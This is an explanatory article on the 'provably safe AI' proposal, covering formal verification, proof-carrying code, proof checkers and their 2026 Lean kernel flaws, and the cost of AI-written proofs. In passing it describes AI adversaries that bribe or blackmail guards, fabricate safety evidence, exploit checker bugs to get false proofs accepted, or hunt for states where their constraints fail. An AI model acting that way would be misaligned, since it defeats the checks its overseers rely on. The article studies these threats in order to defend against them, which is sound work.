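# Provably safe AI: formal verification, mechanistic interpretability and cryptographic guarantees

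## What is the proposal to build provably safe AI?

Provably safe AI is a proposal for keeping control of very capable artificial intelligence by running it only as software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets stated safety requirements. A small program would check the proof, and the chips would block any software that lacked one. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Steve Omohundro, a physicist and AI researcher in Palo Alto, made the proposal. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they called it the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) listed it among the central examples of a wider family of research agendas that seek quantitative guarantees about what an AI system will do.

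### Specifications, proofs and checkers

Most of today's AI consists of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights adjusted by an automatic training process. A network that has learned to add binary numbers, for example, stores its method in those weights, and nobody can read it as they would read code.

Ordinary software allows stricter scrutiny through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a formal specification in every case the mathematical model of the system covers. A formal specification is a requirement written in mathematical language, so that a program either meets it or does not. For example, the compression library zlib must lose no data. Lean (2026) states this requirement as a theorem about a version of zlib that an AI system translated from C: for every string of bytes and every compression level, compressing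 the string and then decompressing it returns the original, provided that the string fits within the stated output limit. The translation passed the library's ordinary test suite, and the AI system then produced a proof of the theorem, which covers every input within that limit.

A proof covers only what its specification states. A pair of programs that returned their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem's requirement while compressing nothing, and the requirement does not cover speed or memory use.

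A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write proofs and a machine checks them. Lean and Isabelle/HOL are two examples. The developers of the seL4 microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, used Isabelle/HOL to verify it. Every proof assistant contains or comes with a proof checker, the small program that accepts or rejects a finished proof, whoever wrote it. A complete checker for Metamath, a deliberately minimal proof language, takes about 300 lines of Python.

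The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to hold of the real system, including the specification, the model of the machine and the checker. The microkernel described in the paper *seL4* has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, and its original proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct. The developers have since extended the proof down to the binary code, so users no longer need to trust the compiler. Cache handling, handwritten assembly and boot code remain in the trusted base, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, and people review those parts by hand.

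A tester, by contrast, runs the finished product on a sample of inputs and checks the outputs. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to test them all, whereas one algebraic proof covers every pair. The difference matters most when an attacker is deliberately searching for an input that causes a failure. A system is secure by design if its structure rules out a stated class of failures and the argument for this is complete before anyone switches the system on. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that "evals", the tests that developers run on AI models to screen for known dangers, are necessary. They deny that passing them is sufficient, because a test can reveal a problem but cannot establish that none exists.

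### The premise and the three steps

The proposal rests on the premise that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. A superhuman adversary might persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who guard a dangerous facility, or fabricate evidence that a system is safe, but it could not find a valid proof of a false statement in a sound logic, because none exists.

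This is useful in practice because proofs are much harder to find than to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, while the time a Metamath checker needs grows only in proportion to the length of the proof it is checking. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, compared the two tasks to finding a needle in a haystack and confirming that what one has found is a needle. People could therefore accept a proof millions of lines long from an AI they neither understand nor trust. They would need to understand only the specification and the checker.

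The proposal has three steps. First, AI discovers algorithms and knowledge, as neural networks already do in training. AI then rewrites what it has discovered as proof-carrying code, software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Finally, a global industry standard requires powerful hardware and operating systems to run only such code, with stricter specifications where the risk is higher. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this policy with drug approval, where a company must satisfy government experts before it may sell a medicine. Under their proposal, society would still agree on the standards, but the hardware would enforce them automatically.

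### Five terms

Tegmark and Omohundro use five terms for the parts of this scheme. The broadest, *provably compliant system*, means hardware, software, a social arrangement or any mixture of these that provably meets certain formal specifications.

*Proof-carrying code* is the software case. George Necula introduced the idea in the 1990s for modest properties such as type safety, the guarantee that a program never treats one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to properties whose proofs are too complex for people to find. *Provably compliant hardware* is the physical counterpart. Their examples are a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key, a plane that cannot fly into buildings, and a graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI) that will not execute code without a proof.

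A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before it allows an action. It extends the idea of a blockchain "smart contract", a program that carries out a transaction once coded conditions are met, to drones, robots and chemical synthesis. Depending on the device, the hardware might check a cryptographic signature, the proof attached to a piece of code, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Because rules need revision, a *provable meta-contract* controls how people create and update other contracts, for instance by fixing a voting procedure. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that, at the highest level, a meta-contract might encode basic human values, which would be much harder to specify than the conditions for opening a lock.

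### Why the deployed systems would not be neural networks

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of a language model look far too messy to verify easily. They acknowledge that this part of their plan is controversial.

They argue that little would be lost, because a neural network's strength lies in learning. Its output changes smoothly as its weights change, so training can improve it in many small steps. A search through all possible Python programs can't proceed this way. Once training ends, they say, this advantage no longer matters, and conventional parallel software could run the same algorithm just as efficiently. Their evidence for this last point is thin. They cite a finding that older methods beat neural networks at basic tasks such as low-dimensional interpolation, but these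 tasks are very different from translation or conversation.

There are two ways to turn what a network has learned into code. A language model could write the program directly, much as a physicist can write down the law of falling bodies without knowing how her own brain predicts where a ball will land. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only an AGI may be able to put most of its own knowledge into code, in which case the method would arrive too late. Alternatively, a second AI with full access to the first one's weights could write the program. This is an automated form of mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms a trained network has learned. In a toy case Tegmark described in December 2023, he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, used an automatic tool to turn the learned method into Python, and then proved in the verification language Dafny that the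 program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

By late 2025, Tegmark had become more hopeful about the direct route. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectured that the more intelligent a mind is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can export as code. On this view, cats can export none, people a modest fraction, and a superintelligence perhaps most of it. A person writes the specification and an AI produces both the code and the proof, a procedure he now calls vericoding. If the conjecture is true, the method improves as AI does, but the worry about timing remains because the best extraction would come from the systems that most need control.

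Training fits awkwardly into the scheme, because it means repeatedly running the network on chips that the industry standard would bar from running unproven code. Either the standard would need to exempt training, or developers would need to prove something about the training process, for example that nothing the network computes can leave the data centre except through the verification step. *Provably Safe Systems* does not work out either option.

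### Who may write what

AI systems would do most of the work in this plan, so Tegmark and Omohundro restrict AI's role. AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. Humans would also control the specification, with AI helping to ensure that it includes everything people want.

The reason for the rule is a trick described by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the UNIX operating system. A compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) planted a secret entrance in UNIX and passed the trick on to any new copy of the compiler, yet the source code of both programs looked clean. Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, pointed out that the entrance would still have been there even if somebody had proven the source code of both correct. He proposed starting with proof checkers, which are short enough for people to write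 and inspect directly on whatever machine they use, and building up trust in larger systems from there.

Short proof checkers are easier to trust than long ones, but they can still have bugs. On 22 July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed a flaw in its kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. That flaw gave attackers no new way to attack Lean. Six days later Lean (2026) fixed a worse one, which Ramana Kumar had discovered. A malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of "False", and therefore of any theorem, even under the strictest checking procedure that Lean recommends. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single crafted proof could exploit both the flaw in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda. Until Lean was fixed, an AI could have made it accept a false statement as proven,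 even though no valid proof of a false statement exists.

Lean's developers already plan for such attacks. In their manual, they class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, alongside deliberate attempts to mislead. For high-risk cases, they recommend that a person write the theorem statement in a trusted environment and that a separate tool check that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. This is close to the division of labour that Tegmark and Omohundro want, but the guarantee still depends on the kernel being correct and the person having stated the right theorem.

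### A bioterrorist attack, gate by gate

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the scheme with a hypothetical attack from the Center for AI Safety's survey of catastrophic AI risks. A terrorist group asks an AGI to design the DNA and shell of a deadly virus and the steps for making it. The group hires a laboratory to synthesise the DNA and put it into the shell, disperses the virus over a city with AI-controlled drones, and then uses AI on social media to spread its message.

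Under provable contracts, the group would need a proof at each step. The biochemical design software would output a design only with a proof that the product is safe for humans. Switching to other software would not help, because data-centre GPUs would run only AI programs with a safety certificate, and chip plants would sell only GPUs with the safety checks built in. Deceiving the laboratory staff would not help either, because the DNA synthesiser would not start without a separate proof. The drones would not take off without a proof that the flight was safe. The propaganda accounts would fail because the group could not prove that a human being was behind them.

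The Decoder's *In their quest for AGI safety, researchers are turning to mathematical proof* described this as a sequential safety net, and the redundancy is its main attraction. The attackers need to pass every gate before the release, so one gate that holds is enough to stop them. (The check on social media accounts is the exception, since it comes into play only once the virus is out.)

Some gates would be much harder to build than others. A drone's specification could be a map of permitted airspace, but a proof that a newly designed molecule is safe for humans would need a mathematical model of human biology that nobody has. A cruder rule, such as a ban on sequences that match known pathogens, might still be useful, but it would not block a truly new virus, which is what the AGI designs in this scenario. Every synthesiser would also need the protective hardware, because anyone with access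 to an unprotected one could bypass the gate at that stage.

Tegmark and Omohundro would start with the facilities they consider most dangerous, nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories. They would then move on to GPUs and the factories and supply chains that produce them. Controlling these could also slow frontier AI development.

### Where the idea came from

Omohundro had been working towards this for more than a decade. His slides in Self-Aware Systems' *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011) list properties to prove about an AI program, such as using only specified resources and reliably shutting down under specified conditions. They also sketch a roadmap in which a first, limited system with proven safety properties helps design better hardware for its successor.

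The joint paper names Omohundro's 2013 article as one of its roots. *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2013) argued that military and economic pressure leads designers to build approximately rational systems, which tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, replicate and become more efficient. Proven limits on resources and self-improvement would restrain these tendencies. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) compared the development path to building a stone arch, which is stable when complete but needs a wooden frame to keep it from collapsing when half built. Limited, provably safe systems would serve as the frame by constructing the safety proofs for more powerful successors with fewer restrictions.

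Omohundro was more cautious about physical machines in 2013 than in his 2023 paper with Tegmark. He wrote in 2013 that people can constrain purely digital systems exactly but physical systems only probabilistically, since a cosmic ray may flip a bit in memory, and that a system with a motive to break its constraints would look for states in which the physical model is wrong. In 2023 he and Tegmark likened the guarantees of provably compliant hardware to immutable laws of physics. The earlier caveat still applies, and they in effect concede it by listing errors in physical models as a problem for future research. The "only path" language also has a precedent in Omohundro's *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015), which held that a rigorously correct argument for a system's safety is a mathematical proof, and that no other path appeared to be open.

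Tegmark came to the subject through neural networks. The joint paper traces his part to "Intelligible Intelligence", a plenary talk at an AI conference in Stockholm in July 2018. An attendee's notes, *Impressions and Links from IJCAI, ECAI 2018* (2018), record his point that people can hardly trust or steer AI they do not understand. A research grant under the same title began that month. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Intelligible Intelligence* describes the core task as developing an algorithm to transform inscrutable networks into the simplest possible conventional code, for people to read or for verification tools to analyse. The suggested applications were modest, such as software that recommends probation.

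The two lines of work came together at a conference on mechanistic interpretability at MIT in May 2023. In *Provably Safe AGI*, presented there, Omohundro (2023) said that existing alignment methods, which train a model towards human preferences, are important but too "soft" to give hard guarantees. He proposed a network of proven contracts instead. The joint paper followed four months later.

### What had still to arrive

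Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that much of the technology for this did not exist in September 2023. They divided producing proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, generating code that meets it, and generating the proof. Machine learning already outperformed people at the first task for many purposes, and people would continue to do the second. The last two had succeeded at the scale of seL4 only through enormous human effort.

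They were confident that AI would take over this work largely because of the trend in theorem proving. An OpenAI system had proven 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems in 2020, and a Meta system reached 82.6% in 2022. They also gave a mathematical reason to expect further progress. A blind search for a proof of length 2n must consider about 2^(2n) candidates, while two separate searches for halves of length n consider 2^n + 2^n. With n = 20, the count falls from about a trillion to about two million. This reduction depends on knowing where to split the problem. They expected language models to find good places to split it, since competent programmers usually have an informal argument for why each piece of their code works. The zlib proof of 2026 is a small example of what they predicted.

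The hardware was further from ready. Secure sections of existing chips, such as Apple's Secure Enclave, already stored keys, and some designs erased them under attack, but engineers had no general theory for proving that a physical device meets a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro listed such a theory among their challenge problems, along with proofs that a device will detect every physically possible form of tampering, and sensors whose readings an adversary cannot fake. Better theorem provers would help with the mathematics of these problems, but they would not measure a chip's physical behaviour or bring about a global standard that every manufacturer follows.

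Tegmark and Omohundro chose to begin with the easier specifications. Nobody knew how to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct", but they thought it quite easy to state formally that no one can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Software that provably met such a requirement would already make powerful AI systems harder to steal or misuse.

| Component | What it must deliver | Standing in September 2023 |
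|---|---|---|
| Formal specification | A precise statement, under human control, of what the system must and must not do | Feasible for narrow requirements such as access control; open for "harm" |
| Algorithm discovery | The capabilities that make the system worth having | Neural networks already did this, in unreadable form |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Learned algorithms in a form that tools can verify | A small research field with early results |
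| Proof-carrying code | Useful software together with a proof that it meets the specification | Possible by hand at great cost; automation incomplete |
| Proof checker | A correct verdict on any proof, whoever wrote it | Available, in as little as 300 lines of code |
| Provably compliant hardware | Chips and devices that run or do only what the specification permits | No general framework; secure chips as forerunners |
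| Provable contract | A compliance check before each dangerous physical action | Smart contracts on blockchains as a model |
| Provable meta-contract | Rules for creating and changing the other contracts | A concept only |

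## How can a program carry a proof of its own safety?

Proof-carrying code began as a way to run untrusted programs safely inside the kernel, the core of an operating system. Some small programs run much faster there, but a mistake in one can corrupt the memory of the whole machine. In the mid-1990s a system could protect itself by interpreting foreign code step by step or by inserting extra checks into it, but both slowed the code down. It could also require a digital signature, but a signature shows only who supplied the code, not whether the code is safe. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the author of the code attach a proof of its safety, which the host system checks once, before the code first runs.

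### From policy to proof

The host first publishes a safety policy, a formal specification of what foreign code may do. The policy includes a precondition, which lists what the host guarantees when it starts the program, such as which memory addresses the program may read. It also includes proof rules, the steps of reasoning that the host will accept. Finally, it includes a generator, which turns any submitted program into a single logical formula called the verification condition. If this formula is true, no instruction in the program can violate the policy.

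The generator works backwards from the last instruction. A return instruction adds no requirement. An instruction that reads memory adds the requirement that the address be readable. When the program adds two numbers and stores the sum, the generator substitutes the sum into the requirements collected so far. At a branch, it adds one requirement for each outcome, which must hold only if that outcome occurs. When it reaches the first instruction, it makes the collected requirements conditional on the precondition and requires the resulting formula to hold for every possible content of the registers and memory.

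Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* divides the life of such a program into three stages: certification, validation and execution. During certification, the code's producer computes the verification condition and proves it. During validation, the host recomputes the condition from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves exactly that formula. Recomputing the condition protects the host from tampering. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula will usually change and the proof will no longer match it. If the proof still matches, the altered code also obeys the policy. The host therefore doesn't need cryptographic keys or trust in the producer.

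Necula and Lee justified the scheme with a theorem about an idealised processor that stops whenever a program attempts a forbidden access. A program whose verification condition has a proof is never stopped this way, provided it starts in a state that satisfies the precondition. The real processor, a DEC Alpha, had no such safety checks, but it would behave like the idealised one on any program that never triggers them.

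They tried this on packet filters, short routines that decide which incoming network packets an application receives. They wrote four in assembly language, each 8 to 47 instructions long. The policy allowed a filter to read the packet and a small scratch memory, to write only to the scratch memory, and to jump only forwards, so every filter had to finish. When their theorem prover did not get stuck, it took 5 to 10 seconds to produce a proof, and the host checked each proof in 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. The filters then ran without further checks, about ten times as fast as the interpreted filters that were standard at the time. After 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on the network they measured, one filter had saved as much time as its check had taken.

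The policy did not require a filter to select the right packets. A filter that rejected everything would have passed.

### One array, one formula

Suppose a host stores n items of 8 bytes each in a row, starting at the address *base*. The array occupies the addresses from *base* up to, but not including, *base* + 8n. The host allows foreign programs to read these bytes and no others. An untrusted author submits a program that takes a number i and returns item i:

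1. If i < 0 or i > n − 1, stop.
2. Read the 8 bytes that start at address *base* + 8i.
3. Return them.

Working backwards, the generator finds nothing to require at step 3. At step 2 it requires that the read start no earlier than the array does and end no later: *base* ≤ *base* + 8i and *base* + 8i + 8 ≤ *base* + 8n. The program reaches step 2 only if i has passed the test in step 1, so the generator makes the test a hypothesis. The verification condition, for all values of *base*, n and i, is:

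0 ≤ i ≤ n − 1 implies *base* ≤ *base* + 8i and *base* + 8i + 8 ≤ *base* + 8n.

In ordinary arithmetic, a short proof covers arrays of every length n and every index i with 0 ≤ i ≤ n − 1. Since i ≥ 0, we have 8i ≥ 0, and adding *base* to both sides gives *base* ≤ *base* + 8i. Since i ≤ n − 1, we have i + 1 ≤ n. Multiplying by 8 gives 8i + 8 ≤ 8n, and adding *base* gives the other inequality, *base* + 8i + 8 ≤ *base* + 8n.

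Suppose the author deletes step 1 to save time. The generator then has no hypothesis to put in front of the two inequalities, so they must hold for every i. They fail when i = n, because the second becomes *base* + 8n + 8 ≤ *base* + 8n, or 8 ≤ 0. If the array has 10 items and starts at address 1000, its last byte is at 1079, and a program asked for item 10 would read addresses 1080 to 1087, which may hold somebody's password. Because the formula is false, no proof of it exists under sound rules. The author can't reuse the old proof either, since it proves a formula with a hypothesis and the host has just computed one without. A subtler mistake, writing i > n in step 1 instead of i > n − 1, also makes the formula false because it lets i = n through.

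The original program can still be unsafe on a real processor. A 64-bit register holds whole numbers from 0 to 2^64 − 1, and a sum that exceeds this range wraps around to the bottom. If *base* = 2^64 − 16, n = 4 and i = 2, the test passes because 2 lies between 0 and 3. But *base* + 8i is 2^64, which wraps to 0, so the program reads the lowest addresses in memory. The inequality *base* ≤ *base* + 8i becomes 2^64 − 16 ≤ 0, which is false.

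We can fix this by also assuming that *base* + 8n < 2^64 in ordinary arithmetic, which means the array ends before the top of the address range. Every sum in the formula is then below 2^64, so nothing wraps and the short proof holds again. This assumption belongs in the precondition because the host decides where to put the array. If the host broke it, the program could read the wrong memory despite carrying a valid proof.

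Necula and Lee's rules account for wrap-around, which happens when a result is too large for a register. In school algebra, adding b to a and then subtracting b gives back a, but their rule permits this step only if a fits in a register. In a later study that linked assembly code to programs in the language Standard ML, Necula kept the presentation simple by ignoring the overflow behaviour of that language's addition.

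### Why finding a proof is hard and checking one is cheap

The array proof was easy to find because each step made the next one clear. But no algorithm can decide, for every formula of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists"), whether it has a proof. A machine that tries all possible proofs in order of length will find one if it exists, but will otherwise search forever.

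Loops are harder to handle because they may run any number of times, so the generator can't just walk backwards through them. Somebody has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every pass. Consider a loop that starts with i = 0 and, while i < n, reads item i and adds 1 to i. Its invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ n. This holds at the start, and each pass preserves it because a pass begins only when i < n. Together with i < n, the invariant gives the hypothesis 0 ≤ i ≤ n − 1 that makes the read safe. The invariant is obvious in this example, but not in most programs. Necula and Lee's prover could not find invariants, so they wrote them by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine. They considered this the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically.

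A checker needs none of this ingenuity. It only confirms that each line of a proof is an assumption or follows from earlier lines by one of the listed rules. This involves no guessing, so the work grows with the length of the proof. But a program with k yes-or-no branches in a row can have 2^k paths, and Necula and Lee warned that a proof could grow exponentially with the size of the program, although this did not happen in their examples. The amount of checking the host must do therefore depends on whether the author can keep the proof short.

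Necula was right to be cautious in writing that checking a proof is "believed to be much easier" than finding one. Deciding whether a formula has a proof of at most a given length is a typical problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody has proven that such problems are hard to solve. If finding proofs turned out to be easy, authors would have less work and the scheme would still be safe, because the host's check would be just as reliable.

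Authors can also change the program until it is easy to prove safe, which people who verify existing software cannot do. An author who cannot show that every caller supplies a valid i can insert the test from step 1, which makes the program slightly slower.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to make proofs easier to find by splitting them into parts. If a proof has 40 steps with two options at each step, a search for the whole proof covers 2^40 candidates. Splitting the proof at a known halfway statement leaves two searches of 2^20 candidates each, about 524,000 times fewer in total. But if the searcher has to guess the halfway statement, it must run two searches for every guess, so after about 524,000 wrong guesses it has done as much work as a search for the whole proof. Tegmark and Omohundro don't estimate how often a good guess is available.

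Necula and Lee's work in 1996 partly supports this optimism. They found that loop invariants, which are intermediate goals of this kind, split a program into separate pieces and tended to shrink the whole proof dramatically. But people had to come up with the invariants. AI systems have been writing proofs since 2020, and whether they can come up with invariants for large programs has to be determined by experiment, not from the counting argument.

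### Who checks the checker?

A checker can be small because it contains almost no mathematics. The 300-line Python checker for Metamath mostly substitutes expressions for variables and compares strings of symbols, while the axioms of logic and set theory are in a separate file that it reads as data. Necula and Lee's checker took about five pages of C, and they considered the method simple enough that any programmer who distrusted their version could write another. Necula later used the same checker for packet filters and the Standard ML extensions, changing only the list of rules.

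The host must trust that list as well. Necula admitted that he and Lee had chosen their rules for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding more as the need arose. The rule that a + b is never less than a, for example, is true of ordinary non-negative numbers but false in a 64-bit register. If a host adopted it, an author could prove the array program safe even for an array that wraps around the top of memory, and a flawless checker would accept the proof. The host must also trust the generator. Klein and Nanz, with two co-authors, dealt with this by proving a generator correct in Isabelle/HOL, and tried it on a simple assembly language with a safety policy for arithmetic overflow. Trust in the generator then depends on Isabelle's own checker, which many more people use and examine.

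Some bugs in a checker are much worse than others. If the checker rejects a valid proof, the author can report the bug or find another proof. But if it accepts an invalid proof of even one contradiction, it will accept any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Someone could then delete the test on i from the array program and still supply a "proof". An honest author would rarely find such a flaw by accident, but a single flaw is enough for a human or AI that is looking for one. The worse of the two Lean flaws from July 2026 was of this kind.

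One defence is to check the same proof with several programs written by different people. Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of such programs, lists Lean's official kernel, written in C++, beside others in Rust, Haskell, C# and the typesetting language TeX. Joachim Breitner, who posts updates on the project, counted five separate checkers in February 2026 in the discussion by Bailey and Breitner (2026), and by November the list had more than a dozen entries. In the same discussion, Chris Bailey, who wrote the Rust kernel nanoda, said it checks Lean's main mathematical library faster than the official kernel does because it has only one job and can therefore use simpler data structures.

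Suppose, for illustration, that each of three kernels has a one-in-ten chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and that the chances are independent. The chance that all three are vulnerable is then one in a thousand. Real kernels are less independent. They all implement the same logic, so an error in the logic would affect all of them, and programmers who read the same description may misread it in the same way. Unrelated flaws can also coincide, as those in Lean and nanoda did in July.

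Some proofs can be checked only by machine. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proven the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of the AI model Claude. He supplied about 17 million lines of Lean code, and a day later the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof after running it through Lean's checker. No person can read that much code, so the confidence rests on the kernel and on the much shorter statement of the theorem. According to the article, having several kernels is reassuring because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. This is a good argument against accidental errors, but it is weaker against a deliberate attack, because an attacker could exploit a different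 bug in each kernel.

A proof can also be valid but prove the wrong thing. In Necula's scheme, the host computes the formula itself, so the author cannot change it. In Lean, a person usually writes the theorem, and the file returned with the proof might contain altered definitions. A dishonest author could redefine "≤" so that it holds between any two numbers, or add i ≤ n − 1 as an axiom.

Lean's tool Comparator guards against both tricks. A person puts the theorem in a trusted file, and the untrusted author submits a second file with the proof. According to its documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, Comparator processes the files in a sandbox, which restricts what they can do to the computer. It then confirms that everything the theorem's statement relies on is identical in both files and that the proof uses only axioms from a permitted list. Finally, it replays the proof in Lean's kernel.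 The version of the documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, adds an option to repeat the check with nanoda. It also gives a precaution against a known vulnerability in the sandbox, since the comparison tool is now part of the trusted base.

Rute (2025) argued that such tools should not use Lean's built-in command for listing a proof's axioms, because that command is user-interface code and may have bugs. In a November discussion, Böving, Rute and Wieser (2025) noted that Comparator had not yet had heavy public use, and that tools of this kind sometimes reject correct work because the same text can mean different things in different files. For a safety check, rejecting correct work is better than accepting incorrect work.

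### What proofs by hand have cost

Packet filters are tiny, and memory safety is a modest requirement. The seL4 microkernel and the C compiler CompCert show how much work it took to prove that larger programs meet their specifications.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the original proof at 200,000 lines of Isabelle, a stack of paper about half a metre high. It covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, which makes about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of code. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the most careful account of the effort. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took 20.5. Of these, 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the two main proofs. (The group's often-quoted total of about 25 person-years also includes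 design and documentation.)

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine-level code it produces behaves as the C program prescribes. Its developers wrote both the compiler and the proof in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq. An early version took about three person-years and had 42,000 lines, of which 76% were the proof, 14% the compiling algorithms and 10% the definitions of the programming languages. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives later totals of 50,000 lines and four person-years. CompCert now handles almost all of the C language on four families of processors, according to the project's site.

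| System | Program | Proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C, of which 7,500 verified | About 200,000 lines of Isabelle | 2.2 person-years for the kernel, 20.5 for the proof |
| CompCert, early version | About 5,900 lines of compiling algorithms in Coq | About 32,000 lines of Coq | About 3 person-years in all |

The two rows are not directly comparable, since a compiler takes an input and produces an output, whereas a kernel manages many programs and must keep its data consistent throughout. CompCert also saves work by relying on the fact that checking an answer is easier than finding one. One of its steps assigns variables to the processor's few registers, a problem with no known fast exact solution. The developers did not verify the program that searches for an assignment, only the short program that checks its answer.

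Most of the work of verifying seL4 went into invariants, the same kind of statement that Necula and Lee had to write by hand. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the larger of the two main proofs, which linked the abstract specification to a detailed design. Klein and colleagues found that later proofs took much less work, because once they had linked the code to a short specification, they could prove further properties of the specification alone. Proving that programs cannot alter memory without authority took only 7.4 person-months.

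The seL4 kernel and its proof together took 22.7 person-years and cost $362 per line. Klein and colleagues estimate that a team using the same methods could verify a comparable new kernel for $127 per line. They compare these figures with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for EAL6, the second-highest level of a common security certification, which gives less assurance than seL4's proof. (Their 2009 paper mistakenly printed $10,000.) Verification also revealed 144 defects in the C code that testing had missed, in addition to the 16 already found through student projects and work on a second version.

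Every change to the software requires more proof work. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to design and write, and the team repaired the proof in about a week. Adding interrupts and a new way of managing memory took another 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof work. A change called reply capabilities affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and re-verification took a person-year, 17% of the original proof effort.

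If the lower estimate of $127 per line held at any size, a proof for a million lines of new software would bring the total cost to $127 million, before any revisions. The seL4 figures don't show that costs grow in proportion to size, and the experience with reply capabilities suggests that they may grow faster when the parts of a system depend heavily on one another. Few developers could pay that much for software they revise every few weeks, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs AI to write the proofs.

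## How well can AI now write proofs about software?

By late 2026, AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs about widely used software on a scale that no human team had attempted. In October, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had proven that 239 test programs, which exercise 123 open-source libraries, do not crash. In November, Google DeepMind reported that its AI agents had proven security properties of the compiled code behind the messaging app Signal. Tegmark and Omohundro had expected AI to take over writing proofs, and it largely has for properties like these. People still wrote or approved the requirements in both projects.

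### From theorems to small programs

The 2023 forecast started from mathematics, where the best AI score on a set of Metamath theorems had risen from 56.5% in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022. Much of that gain came from training on the test theorems, without seeing their proofs. Before that training, Meta's system scored only 65.4%. None of these scores measured how well AI could prove things about programs.

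*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, tested that directly. It contains 12,504 formal specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and 7,141 in Lean. For each one, a model must write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification, and the verifier accepts or rejects the result. For example, a task might ask for a program that sorts a list, with a specification that requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain exactly the same items as the input.

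General-purpose language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust (using the verifier Verus) and 27% in Lean. Dafny passes most proof steps to an automatic solver, so a model mainly has to supply loop invariants and other hints, whereas in Lean it has to write out much more of the proof. This can't fully explain the gap, because Verus also relies on a solver. Harder tasks don't explain the low score in Rust either, because of 157 tasks attempted in both languages, 87.3% were solved by at least one model in Dafny but only 46.8% in Verus. Adding a plain-English description of the task did not help, and the share solved by at least one model in Verus fell to 37.8%.

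Models could already complete nearly all tasks of the easiest kind. DafnyBench contains 782 existing programs that lack only the hints the verifier needs. At least one model completed 96.8% of them, up from a best result of 68% a year earlier. A set of 4,006 Lean tasks was much harder. GPT-5 solved 38.0% and the next-best model 12.7%, and all the models together solved 41.8%.

Most of these tasks are short and self-contained, but a proof about real software depends on definitions and earlier proofs spread across many files. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) therefore used the vericoding benchmark alongside Dalek Bench, in which a model must complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing code repository. The scores from 2025 also predate several generations of models. Whole projects from 2026 are better evidence of what AI can now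 do.

### A few dollars per line

Cryptographic code was an early target because it is compact, critical and comparatively easy to specify. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes one effort, in which a tool called Aeneas translates Rust programs into Lean and AI models then prove properties of them. The algorithms included SHA-3, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, and ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key and is designed to resist quantum computers. Verification cost "a few dollars per line" of Rust on average, but this varied widely between algorithms and between models.

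The seL4 microkernel and its proof cost $362 per line, roughly a hundred times as much. But that figure includes designing and writing the kernel, while the newer one covers only verification, and a kernel has far more interacting parts than a hash function. Nobody has shown that a rate of $3 to $5 per line would hold for a million lines of ordinary software. If it did, verifying them would cost $3 million to $5 million. At the $127 per line that Klein and colleagues estimated for verifying a new kernel comparable to seL4 by hand, it would cost $127 million.

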